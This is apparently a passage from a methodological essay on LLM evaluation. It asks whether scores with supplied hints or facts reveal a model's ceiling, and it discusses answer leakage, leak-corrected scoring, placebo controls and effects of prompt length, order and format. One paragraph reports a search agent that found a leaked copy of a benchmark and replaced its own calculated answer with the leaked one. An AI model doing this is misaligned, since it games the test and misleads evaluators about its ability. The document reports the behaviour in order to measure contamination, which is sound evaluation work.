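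Comparing the limit with a real search system also requires care. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models received all the right articles mixed with 20 others, while the search system had to search 609 articles. The paper notes that the difference in scores is therefore the whole drop caused by searching a large collection. It doesn't show how the search system would have scored on the smaller set.

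The limit on knowledge is further from what the experiment measures, because no prompt changes what the model has stored. To estimate this limit from the score with supplied facts, a researcher has to assume that reading a fact in the prompt helps the model as much as having it stored, and that the supplied text didn't give away the answer.

The experiment is weak evidence of the best possible performance, because it changes only the supplied text. In the test by Choubey and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 might have scored higher with a larger output allowance and no new facts. The form of the question also matters. *Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026) reports a test on detective novels in which a small model was given the right paragraphs. It answered 79% of questions correctly when the correct option was D, but only 22 to 53% when it was A, B or C.

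A study of a simpler system shows how much the value of information depends on what a system can do with it. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested a program, containing no language model, that divides money among investments in a simulated market whose hidden state is always boom, stagnation or crisis. The test compared the best fixed mix of two portfolios with strategies that were always given the true state. When a strategy could only switch between the two portfolios, this information raised return relative to risk by 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.08, so it might have been worthless. When a strategy could use a different portfolio for each state, the gain was 0.28, with the same margin. A language model that has the right facts but must answer immediately may resemble the strategy limited to two portfolios.

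### What a rough limit can still do

Defenders of the ceiling view can reply that developers seldom need the exact maximum. They need to know whether to work on the search tool or on the model, and a rough limit can be enough to decide. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), most models answered 67 to 91% of questions correctly when the prompt contained all the necessary facts. The paper calls this result both an "upper bound" and a "reference point", and argues that if a model does far worse when it has to search, the search is the more plausible cause. This conclusion would hold even if the true maximum were several points higher or lower.

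Supplying help in stages can narrow down the cause further. *DocScope* (2026) gave four models the correct pages of a long document, then also described where on those pages to look, and finally added the facts found there. It concluded that the models' main difficulty was extracting facts from the page, not finding it.

Researchers can draw such conclusions without claiming a ceiling. Wu, Li and colleagues call the score when the model is given the right quotations a "reference condition". That score fell from 81.6 to 69.8 when the answer required three or more documents instead of one. With an ordinary search tool, the score fell from 72.8 to 32.7. Combining more documents is harder even with perfect evidence, but that seems to account for only about 12 of the 40 points lost with the search tool, so most of the loss came from the search.

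The reply works when the gap is much larger than any likely error in the limit. In *ListQA*, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 50 points from a Wikipedia page, so an error of five points in either direction wouldn't have changed the diagnosis. But on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored only 0.034 higher with isolated evidence than with the full context. A few useful sentences that weren't marked as evidence could change a gap that small, so it is weak evidence of how well the model handles long texts.

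A rough limit is also less informative when the supplied text makes no difference. Alzahrani argues that if replacing one part of a system with a perfect version improves the result, that part was holding the system back. If nothing improves, the part may still have been holding the system back, because a later part may be wasting the improvement. Telling the investment program the true state of the market had no detectable effect. But the part that received this information passed on only 29% of the difference in average returns between a boom and a crisis, so the test could not show whether the program's own guesses about the market were good enough.

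The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a model doesn't know the equation for potassium chlorate and also misplaces the decimal point whenever it divides. Supplying the equation won't raise its score, so the missing knowledge will seem not to matter. After a developer fixes the division, supplying the same equation could correct every wrong answer.

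## Whether the supplied text gives away the answer

Supplied text can also raise a score by giving away the answer. If the prompt for the potassium chlorate question contains the sentence "The answer is 19.2 g", almost any model will get the question right, so its score won't measure its knowledge of chemistry. This problem, called leakage, occurs when a hint reveals something the researcher meant the model to work out, either the answer or the choices that lead to it.

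Text that contains the answer can spoil a test, depending on what the test measures. The news articles in *OKBench* contain the answers to its questions, but the model's task is to find the answer in the article, so supplying the articles doesn't spoil the test. An article that states the conclusion would, however, spoil a test of how well a model reasons from known facts.

If the supplied text leaks the answer, the score sets too high a ceiling on the model's ability, and a developer who relies on it could spend months adding knowledge to a model that can't do the reasoning. A missing fact is easier to notice because it makes the ceiling too low, and the model may later beat it.

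### How a hint can leak

A hint can leave out the answer and still give the result of the step just before it. Suppose a problem asks for the mass of oxygen released by 0.4 mol of a reactant, and the hint is "The reaction releases 0.6 mol of oxygen." The model then only has to multiply 0.6 by 32, the molar mass of oxygen in g/mol. A model that tends to skip the mole ratio, and would have answered 12.8 g, now gets 19.2 g without using the ratio.

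In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much weaker models gain from reading a stronger model's written reasoning. They split the reasoning into ten parts and gave the weaker models progressively more of it, from the first part alone to all ten. On AIME problems, the complete reasoning brought the weaker models to within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones on average. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, had solved 15.6% of the problems by itself, while the stronger models had solved 70 to 84%. Accuracy with the complete reasoning is not a reasonable estimate of the limit of Qwen3-0.6B's mathematical ability. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the supplied text had stated the answer.

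The choice of facts can also give away part of the solution. The list for the potassium chlorate problem includes the molar mass of oxygen but omits that of potassium chloride, the other product. A model can infer from this that the calculation doesn't involve potassium chloride, which a student with a full table of molar masses would have to work out. Li and colleagues noticed that the order of the facts can also reveal the method.

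In a multiple-choice test, a hint can rule out options. Suppose a question asks how much oxygen is released when 49 g of potassium chlorate decomposes, and the options are 12.8 g, 19.2 g, 49 g and 73.5 g. If the hint mentions that solid potassium chloride remains after the reaction, the oxygen must weigh less than 49 g. A reader can then rule out the last two options without knowing what a mole is.

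A writer who has seen the answer can leak it without stating it, because they know which details matter and tend to dwell on them, even after promising not to reveal the result. In *KLEAR*, a study of Korean exam questions, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 each question with its options and correct answer, and asked for a step-by-step solution that also explained why the other options were wrong. They then took 150 of these solutions, removed all 218 explicit statements of the final answer, and gave what remained back to GPT-5.4 with the questions and options. It answered all 150 questions correctly, compared with 118 when it had only the questions and options.

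Kim and colleagues wanted the solutions as reference material for labelling the questions, so the solutions should contain enough to reach the answer. But they would produce a "ceiling" of 100% if used as hints in a test of ability. Some of the 32 extra correct answers may reflect knowledge that GPT-5.4 hadn't recalled, but the experiment can't distinguish those from answers the model reached because the text argued against every other option.

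### Mixing in irrelevant facts

Mixing irrelevant facts into the list and shuffling it prevents the prompt from revealing which facts the solution uses and in what order. Three facts can appear in six orders, so an unshuffled list can reveal the order the solution follows. If the list also contains three irrelevant facts, the model has to find the right three among 20 possible sets of three.

The remedy works only if the irrelevant facts seem relevant. The molar mass of potassium chloride would work because a confused student might use it, but any model would ignore the capital of France.

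Shuffling also doesn't remove facts that state the answer or a step next to it. "The reaction releases 0.6 mol of oxygen" reveals as much in fifth place as in first. If the prompt includes a plan, the plan restores the order that shuffling removed. Even with shuffling, GPT-4 had seen the answers when it wrote the hints. Li and colleagues published no scores for the original lists, so it is unclear how much the order of the facts helped.

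### Measuring how much a hint gives away

Information theory measures leakage in bits, as the amount a hint adds to what a reader knows about the answer after seeing the question. One bit halves the number of equally likely options, so a reader with no idea which of four options is correct needs 2 bits to identify it. A hint that rules out two wrong options supplies 1 bit, and a hint that states the answer supplies 2.

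Readers usually have some idea of the answer already, so the general formula uses probabilities:

information = log₂ (probability of the correct answer with the hint / probability without it)

If a hint rules out two of four equally likely options, it raises a model's probability of the correct option from 25% to 50% and supplies log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It supplies nothing if the model could already rule out those two options from the question alone. A hint that raises the probability from 25% to 80% supplies about 1.7 bits. A misleading hint has a negative value because it lowers the probability of the correct option.

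How much of the answer the supplied text gives away depends on who or what is using it. If a question asks for the mass of oxygen released, "The reaction releases 0.6 mol of oxygen" is enough for a chemist to answer it, but the statement helps little if a model can't produce oxygen's molar mass. Researchers therefore have to say which model they used to measure how much the text gives away.

A high value doesn't necessarily mean that a hint is a good explanation. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RORA* with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. One kind of hint gave relevant facts, for instance that horses are bigger than people. Another gave only the sentence "The answer is True" (or False). With a small language model as the reader, the facts scored 0.121 and the bare answer 0.673. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, those are about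 0.17 and 0.97 bits. The bare answer, which explains nothing, thus supplied nearly all of the one bit that a yes-or-no answer can hold.

Their own method tries to measure only the information that doesn't give away the answer. It uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer even without the question, rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn, and trains the reader to ignore them. With this method, the facts scored 0.115, almost as much as before, while the score for the bare answer fell to 0.038. The method is still far from exact, since its scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements of how much new information each contained, but the correlation for an earlier measure was only 0.05.

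Questions without options have no fixed list of answers to narrow down, so they need a different approach. *TriviaHG* (2024), a dataset of hints for trivia questions, uses a language model to propose up to 20 plausible answers and check which fit the hint. The "convergence" score is the share that the hint rules out, or zero if the hint doesn't fit the correct answer. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) uses the same score to choose sentences for a prompt. The score is easy to understand but can exaggerate how much a hint gives away. A hint that eliminates 18 of 19 wrong answers scores at least 0.9, yet the reader still has to choose between two answers. If all 20 answers were equally likely at first, one of the original 4.3 bits of uncertainty remains.

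### Correcting a score for leaks

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right without hints and 70 with them, and that the hint states the answer on 20 of the 30 newly correct questions. Dropping those 20 questions leaves 50 correct answers out of 80, or 62.5%.

This is still too high for the whole test. The model got all 20 dropped questions wrong without help, so the remaining 80 are easier on average, and its unaided score on them is 50% instead of 40%. The hints therefore added 12.5 points on these questions, compared with an apparent 30 on the full test. Relative error reduction also falls by half, from 50% (30 of 60 errors) to 25% (10 of 40). If clean hints would have fixed a quarter of the dropped questions too, the score on all 100 would be 40 + 10 + 5 = 55%.

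Hints for questions that the model could already answer also need to be checked for leaks. These leaks are easy to overlook because they don't change the result, but keeping these questions while dropping the other questions with leaking hints inflates the score. If 15 of the 40 questions that the model could already answer had leaking hints, dropping them as well leaves 35 correct answers out of 65, or about 54%. Relative error reduction stays at 25% because it counts only questions that the model originally got wrong.

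All these figures depend on guesses about how the model would have performed with hints that didn't give away the answer. Rewriting the leaking hints and rerunning the questions is better than any correction, when feasible.

### Finding the answers online

The answer can also leak into the prompt when nobody has written a hint. An agent that searches the web adds what it finds to its own prompt, and this sometimes includes the test itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three search agents from the company Perplexity for cases in which an agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models.

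On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, this happened on about 3.4% of questions with each agent. In one case, an agent calculated an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and gave the uploaded answer instead.

The agents did better on the affected questions from this exam, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, agents were no more accurate on affected questions than on others, but blocking the site still lowered one agent's accuracy on the affected ones. Comparing the two groups of questions had missed this effect.

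A 15% fall on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point at most, but blocking one website doesn't remove copies of the questions in papers and blogs. When the researchers limited the search to pages older than each test, scores on Humanity's Last Exam were again lower than with an unrestricted search. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate newer information, and the date filter could miss pages without a date.

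The same precautions make sense when the supplied text comes from a web search. A page that discusses the test question may look like excellent background material because it contains the solution.

### Ways to check for leaks

Researchers have several controls, each catching a different kind of leak. One uses a sister question, a different question that depends on the same knowledge.

| Control | What it catches | What it can miss |
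|---|---|---|
| Show a model the hint without the question | An answer stated in any wording, or a hint that points to one option | Steps that reveal the answer only to a reader who knows the question |
| Mask the answer in the hint | The exact word or number | Paraphrases, neighbouring steps, clues in the surrounding grammar |
| Give the question and hint to a weak model | Answers that need only copying or one trivial step | Leaks that only a capable model can use |
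| Use facts written for a sister question | Facts chosen or worded to suit this question's answer | Facts that are revealing for both questions |
| Write the hints before the questions | Any influence of the question or answer on the hint | Questions that repeat the hint's wording |

The most direct check is to hide the question, because general knowledge should be of little use to a reader who can't see it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this check to explanations that people had written for two sets of questions. A small language model that saw only the explanation picked the right answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had three possible answers, so some of the correct answers were luck.

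The check also missed leaks. The small model failed to identify the answer from 214 of 600 sampled explanations, which were written by people or by a model. Human readers identified it from 87 of those 214. A stronger reader finds more leaks, which is a reason to use one at least as capable as the model under test.

Hase and colleagues kept the leaking explanations in their analysis because they considered leakage normal in a good explanation. They calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averaged the two with equal weight. Suppose 80 leaking hints raise accuracy by 30 points and 20 non-leaking ones raise it by 4. The ordinary average is 24.8 points, but the average of the two groups is 17. This method limits the influence of leaks without removing it. It fails if every hint leaks, as with the bare-answer hints used by Jiang and colleagues, because there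 is no non-leaking group to average.

A similar check works for questions about pictures. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a hint-writing model on examples from a writer that had seen the answers. An editor sent back 8.4% of the first drafts of those examples, and the researchers discarded the 2.6% that still broke the rules after revision. They later read 100 of the trained model's hints and found no leaks. They also trained small text-only models to guess the correct option, with and without the hint, and the hint never helped significantly. This is good evidence against crude leaks, though models that small might miss a leak that takes some knowledge to decode.

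Masking the answer in the supplied text is simpler but harder to interpret. *A-OKVQA* (2022), a set of questions about photographs, includes human-written explanations. When GPV-2, the best model in the study, received one explanation with each question, its multiple-choice score rose from 53.7% to 67.2%. When the researchers replaced the answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the explanation, the score was 58.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the answer's words. When the model wrote its own answers without seeing options, its score rose from 40.7 to 51.7 with the full explanation but only to 43.9 with the masked one.

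Some of the remaining gain may still come from leakage. People wrote these explanations to justify the correct answer, so the unmasked text may also point to it. For this reason, *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) calls them "answer-derived" and uses them only to estimate an upper bound. Masking can also leave grammatical clues. In "She [blank] ride horses", the form "ride" suggests that the blank hides "can" or "doesn't", and Jiang and colleagues found in early experiments that models exploit such clues. But masking may also remove a word that a legitimate explanation needs, so the 58.3% could be too low.

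Searching the hints for the answer can raise false alarms and miss hints that nearly give the answer away. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved each problem and then wrote a hint for it. A search for the correct answers flagged four hints, all false alarms. Three contained numbers from chemical names, and one repeated an angle given in the problem. A search for "19.2" would also miss the hint "0.6 mol of oxygen", even though that amount of oxygen gas weighs 19.2 g.

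Testing a weak model can reveal whether a hint gives away the answer. If the model can't do stoichiometry but can multiply 0.6 by 32, and it succeeds once given the hint, then the hint supplied the difficult part of the solution. A weak model might also succeed legitimately, because the prompt now contains the one fact it lacked. Trying the same hint on a related question helps to tell the two cases apart, since a real fact should be useful there too.

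Kim and colleagues built their main experiment around sister questions. For each original exam question, a language model listed the knowledge behind it, including the knowledge behind the wrong options, and then wrote new questions that depended on the same knowledge. When the researchers supplied facts, each prompt contained three from that list. The writer of these facts hadn't seen the new question, and all new questions from the same original came with the same three facts. On the harder type of question, where the model must decide which of two competing rules applies, seven of the eight models scored between 62.7% and 94.3% with the facts. So the facts didn't just give away the answers, as solutions written by someone who could see the answer nearly did. But because the new questions were based on the same list, the model could still tell from the facts which area of knowledge to use.

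This control can also make a hint incomplete. If someone were asked how much potassium chloride the reaction produces, they would list the molar mass of potassium chloride but not of oxygen. A model given this list with the oxygen question would lack a fact it needed, so its supplied score could be too low.

The answer cannot influence text that was written before the question. This is an advantage of supplying source pages, such as the Wikipedia pages in *ListQA*, instead of specially written hints. However, the researcher still chooses the page because it contains the answer, and an annotator who writes a question from a page may reuse its wording, which lets a model find the right line by matching words.

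### Where to draw the line

Someone who treats the supplied score as a ceiling can reply that some leakage is unavoidable, because knowledge with no bearing on the answer would be useless. *HintEval* (2025), a set of tools for judging hints, offers some evidence for this. It compared five qualities of hints on two datasets, and the only consistent relationship was that hints which ruled out more answers also leaked more. Yet when people rated 2,214 hints from 1 to 5, the average was 3.57 for narrowing down the answer and only 1.76 for giving it away. A hint can evidently narrow the possibilities a good deal before readers feel that it gives away the answer.

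No threshold on the amount of information separates supplying knowledge from leaking the answer. For a competent chemist, the balanced equation and the two molar masses fully determine the answer to the potassium chlorate question, so they supply as much information as the sentence "The answer is 19.2 g". The difference is that the model still has to do the calculation when it is given only the equation and the molar masses.

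Papers differ on how much the supplied text may reveal. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) has a language model check each hint for a mathematics problem and reject it only if it contains the answer or something mathematically equivalent. It allows methods and partial set-ups, so "0.6 mol of oxygen" would probably pass. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* also forbids intermediate results that make the answer trivial to recover, which would exclude the oxygen hint. *SkillsBench* bars Skills that contain the solution to a particular task.

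One workable test is to change the question and check whether the hint is still true and useful. If the amount of potassium chlorate doubles to 98 g, the equation and molar masses are still useful, but "0.6 mol" is now wrong because it was part of the answer to the original question. "Multiply the moles by 3/2" still works, because the ratio is the same for any amount of potassium chlorate. It is wrong for hydrogen peroxide, though, since two molecules of that produce only one of oxygen. "Apply the ratio in the balanced equation" works in both cases. How much of the question to change depends on what the researcher wants the model to do. If reading the ratio off the equation is part of the test, the hint should work for other substances too.

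When a question asks for a single fact, supplying that fact gives away the answer. For example, the only useful fact for "How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court of Korea?" is that there are nine. Kim and colleagues judged that 61.1% of the 7,340 questions in three Korean benchmarks needed only direct recall. On such questions, a model's score with the fact supplied measures whether it can read and copy, whatever precautions the researcher takes.

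Even for questions that need several steps, there may be no natural point at which help becomes leakage. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on, after rewording the solutions to leave out the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of text, but slowly until the prompt contained most of the solution. A researcher who supplied three tenths of the solution would therefore report a much lower ceiling for the same model than one who supplied nine tenths, even though neither hint would state the answer.

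## How the length, order and wording of the supplied text change the score

A hint does more than add knowledge, even if it doesn't reveal the answer. Putting the balanced equation and two molar masses before the potassium chlorate question makes the prompt several times longer, and the question no longer comes first. The prompt also reads more like a textbook, so the model may show its working in that style, or it may write less because part of the solution is already supplied. Any of these changes can affect the score, so subtracting the unaided score from the score with the facts supplied doesn't measure the effect of the added knowledge alone.

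### Short facts are easy to miss

Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, tested whether the length of the correct passage affects a model's score. They took questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics, and prepared three versions of the correct passage for each. The short version contained just enough to answer the question, and the medium and long versions added relevant material, such as the neighbouring paragraphs of a Wikipedia article. They then placed the passage at different points among other texts that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. In the biomedical test, these other texts totalled roughly 20,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), or about 30 pages.

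All seven models did worse with the short passages. These are the biomedical results for three of them, in percent correct:

| Model | Short passage alone | Short passage among other text | Long passage alone | Long passage among other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 48 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 77 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98 | 74 | 100 | 92 |

Short passages were also more sensitive to position. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of the biomedical questions correctly when the short passage came first and 33% when it came near the end. With the long passage, its score fell from 84% to 65%.

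The short biomedical passage was the answer written as a sentence, so the models often missed an answer that was in the prompt. Treating Gemini's 48% as a ceiling would mistake a failure to pick out one sentence for a limit on its knowledge of biomedicine or its reasoning.

This matters because hints are usually short, such as a list of facts or a three-step plan. A short hint is fine when the prompt contains little else, since the short passages worked about as well as the long ones when they stood alone. It may work less well when a researcher adds it to a long document or to the history of an agent's work. Mixing a few irrelevant facts into a list, as Li and colleagues did, adds far less text and should do less harm.

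Making the hint longer might help, but the experiment doesn't show that length itself caused the benefit. The long biomedical passage gives the answer in database rows and then again in a sentence, so repetition may explain part of the benefit. A long passage also takes up a larger share of the prompt, and Bianchi and colleagues did not control for this.

### Added length can hurt by itself

A model can find the right text in a long prompt and still do worse than it would with a short one. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the information needed to solve a problem and the final question. To test retrieval, they also asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. With prompts of about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam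 problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompts.

To test whether distraction caused the drop, the researchers replaced the essays with blank space. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48%. They then blocked two models from reading the filler, which left only the distance between the information and the question. At 30,000 tokens, the models still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. Moving the information next to the question, after the blank space, didn't fully solve the problem either. The cause may be that models see some positions in a text much more often than others during training.

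The larger commercial models in the study generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on elementary arithmetic problems and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the arithmetic problems. Du and colleagues also found that scores partly recovered when the model copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem from a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this method raised Mistral 7B's arithmetic score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

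Few hints approach 30,000 tokens, but much shorter additions can lower the score when a question requires several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 57.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly with 256 tokens of text and 33.0% with 1,024, which is less than two pages. On SQuAD, where a single phrase answers the question, its score fell only from 63.5% to 59.5%. The extra text was irrelevant, so these losses reflect distraction as well as length.

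Extra text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer additions shortened it by 50%. In a closer analysis of 30 olympiad mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. This complicates estimates of a model's ceiling, because hard problems are where the limit should show. A long hint could supply the missing fact but also cut short the reasoning the model needed to use it.

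### Where the facts sit and in what order

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models made the least use of a document when it was in the middle of a long prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested for the effect again in models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Whether the effect persists seems to depend on the surrounding text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on prompts filled out with other problems. When the filler included solutions, three of the four models were nearly as accurate on problems in the middle of a 64,000-token prompt as on problems at the end, with a difference of no more than 6 points. When the filler contained only questions, all four still did worse in the middle, perhaps because they confused the real question with the others.

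The order of the facts used to matter a great deal. *Order Matters!* (2024) describes earlier work in which shuffling the premises of a logical argument out of proof order lowered accuracy by more than 30%. If the models that Li and colleagues tested were this sensitive to order, shuffling could have made the facts seem much less useful than they were.

Newer models handle shuffling better, at least on simple problems. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about a line of people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.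 However, a model can answer these questions from a single statement about someone at the end of the line, so order may matter more when the model has to follow every step.

Changing the order can also help. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacious answers in most of the models tested. The order that seems natural to researchers may therefore not be the best one for the model, so testing several random orders is safer.

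### Wording, format and the scorer

The best-known measurement of sensitivity to format comes from Sclar and colleagues (2023). As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts, small changes in the layout of a prompt moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. Recent models vary much less, but they still vary. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The table shows how many points each model lost, averaged over the tests, under the most harmful change of each type:

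| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Characters added before and after the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and a carefully written hint shouldn't contain typos. But a 5.7-point loss from a paraphrase is as large as many gains that researchers attribute to hints. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by typos, missing words and extra spaces from 2.79 points to 2.38.

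Part of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 phrasings of the instructions. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program scored the model by the probability it gave to each option. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was half a point.

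Rigid scoring can make a hint look useful when it only changes the format of the model's answer. Suppose the scoring program accepts "19.2 g" but not "19.2 grams". A model that writes "grams" without a hint may switch to "g" after reading one that uses the symbol, and its score will rise even though the hint did not help it solve the problem. The formatting instructions and scoring method should be the same with and without the hint.

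Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, put pairs of French and English words in front of English questions for a very small model trained only on French. Its scores seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points, but the prompts with the word pairs asked for the answer in French, while the prompts without them used English. When both versions used French, the average gain fell to 2.3 points.

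### Comparing the hint with a placebo

Wasserman and Beauchemin then checked whether this smaller gain came from the words' meanings. They replaced the relevant word pairs with the same number of unrelated ones, a kind of placebo text that matches a hint in length and style but offers no help. The model scored 43.8% with the question alone, 46.1% with relevant pairs and 46.4% with unrelated ones, so the translations themselves apparently contributed nothing.

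When the content does help, a placebo shows how much of the gain it accounts for. Suppose a model scores 40% unaided, 44% with placebo text and 60% with the correct facts:

- Apparent gain from the hint: 60 − 40 = 20 points
- Gain from adding any such text: 44 − 40 = 4 points
- Gain from the content: 60 − 44 = 16 points

The choice of baseline also changes the relative error reduction. The hint removes 20 of 60 errors per hundred questions (33%) when compared with the unaided score, while its content removes 16 of 56 (about 29%) when compared with the placebo score.

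The placebo score also changes the estimate of the ceiling. A model that had stored the facts in training would receive only the question, so it would not get the four points that come from extra text. Its expected score would be 40 + 16 = 56%, rather than 60%. If the placebo had lowered the score to 36%, the content would be worth 24 points, and the estimate would rise to 64%. Both estimates assume that the effect of adding text and the effect of its content add up. This assumption may be wrong, since a model that has to use the text may lose more points because of its length than one that can ignore it.

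Placebo text seemed to lower scores slightly in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026). Nine model configurations attempted 56 data-science tasks and passed 68.3% with the task alone, 67.5% with relevant instructions written by a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, and 66.9% with a placebo, equally long instructions about setting up office supplies. Scores with the relevant instructions were therefore 0.8 points lower than with no instructions and 0.6 points higher than with the placebo, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The margin of error for the second difference runs from −2.2 to +3.4 points, so even an experiment of this size can't detect a small effect of content. Huang also warns that the office instructions are not a "harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does.

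The placebo's position also affects the score. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them without writing out any reasoning. Adding a count of 50 numbers between the question and the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, apparently because the model used the extra space for hidden calculation. Filler before the question gave no benefit. If a hint follows the question but its placebo comes before, researchers would mistake any gain from the extra space for an effect of the hint's content.

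*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that researchers can't separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content without a control of this kind. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) recommends a placebo of equal length as a default. For the potassium chlorate question and others like it, a clean experiment could include these versions, shown here with invented scores:

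| Version | Text added to the question | Average score | Range across variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | None | 40 | 38–42 |
| Placebo text | A passage of equal length, in the same style, about how factories make glass | 44 | 42–46 |
| True but unhelpful facts | The melting point of potassium chlorate, the boiling point of oxygen and similar facts | 44 | 41–46 |
| Correct facts | The balanced equation and the two molar masses | 60 | 56–63 |

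The unhelpful facts test whether text about chemistry raises the model's score even when it doesn't help answer the question. In this example it doesn't, since the score is the same as with the passage about glass. The researcher would write several paraphrases of each text, put the facts in several random orders, and keep the position of the text, the answer instructions and the scoring the same. Reporting the range of scores matters because a single average doesn't show how much they vary with the wording. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the rule used to combine the results.

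### Choosing the best format

Reporting the best result from many formats can overestimate a model's ceiling, the most it could score, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose 20 formats are equally good, each with a true score of 60%, and the results have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the 20 results will average about 65.6%. Trying more formats would raise that average further, although the model would be no better at the task.

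Using a single format has the opposite problem. If three formats have true scores of 55%, 60% and 65%, a researcher who picks one at random will report 60% on average, five points below the best format's score. The shortfall can be far larger if the model is sensitive to format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character separating the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

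The researcher can solve most of this problem by choosing the best format on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't raise the reported score. If the formats are equally good, the reported score will average 60%, as it should. If one is really better, most of its advantage will remain. The score can still be lower than the true maximum, because a format the researcher didn't try might do better.

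### Whether strong models still need these controls

Defenders of the ceiling view can reply that these problems mostly affect older or smaller models, and the newest measurements largely support that reply. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average score by at most half a point in either direction at each of four levels of reasoning. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points when it answered without reasoning, but at most 0.6 when it reasoned first. Very long prompts also lower scores less than they once did. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% with prompts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60% over the same range, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

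Rewording also matters less when a model reasons at length. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5.4 with medium or high reasoning effort averaged at least 98.8% on both the original and the reworded statements for lines of up to 1,024 people. But with 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the reworded statements. Jiang and Zhai also changed other features of the prompts at that size, so length may not be the only cause.

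For a strong model that reasons before answering, a short hint probably has a placebo effect of a point or two at most. That is too little to matter for large gains like those in *ListQA*, but it could account for much of a small gain, such as the 1.9 points QwQ-32B gained from background facts in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

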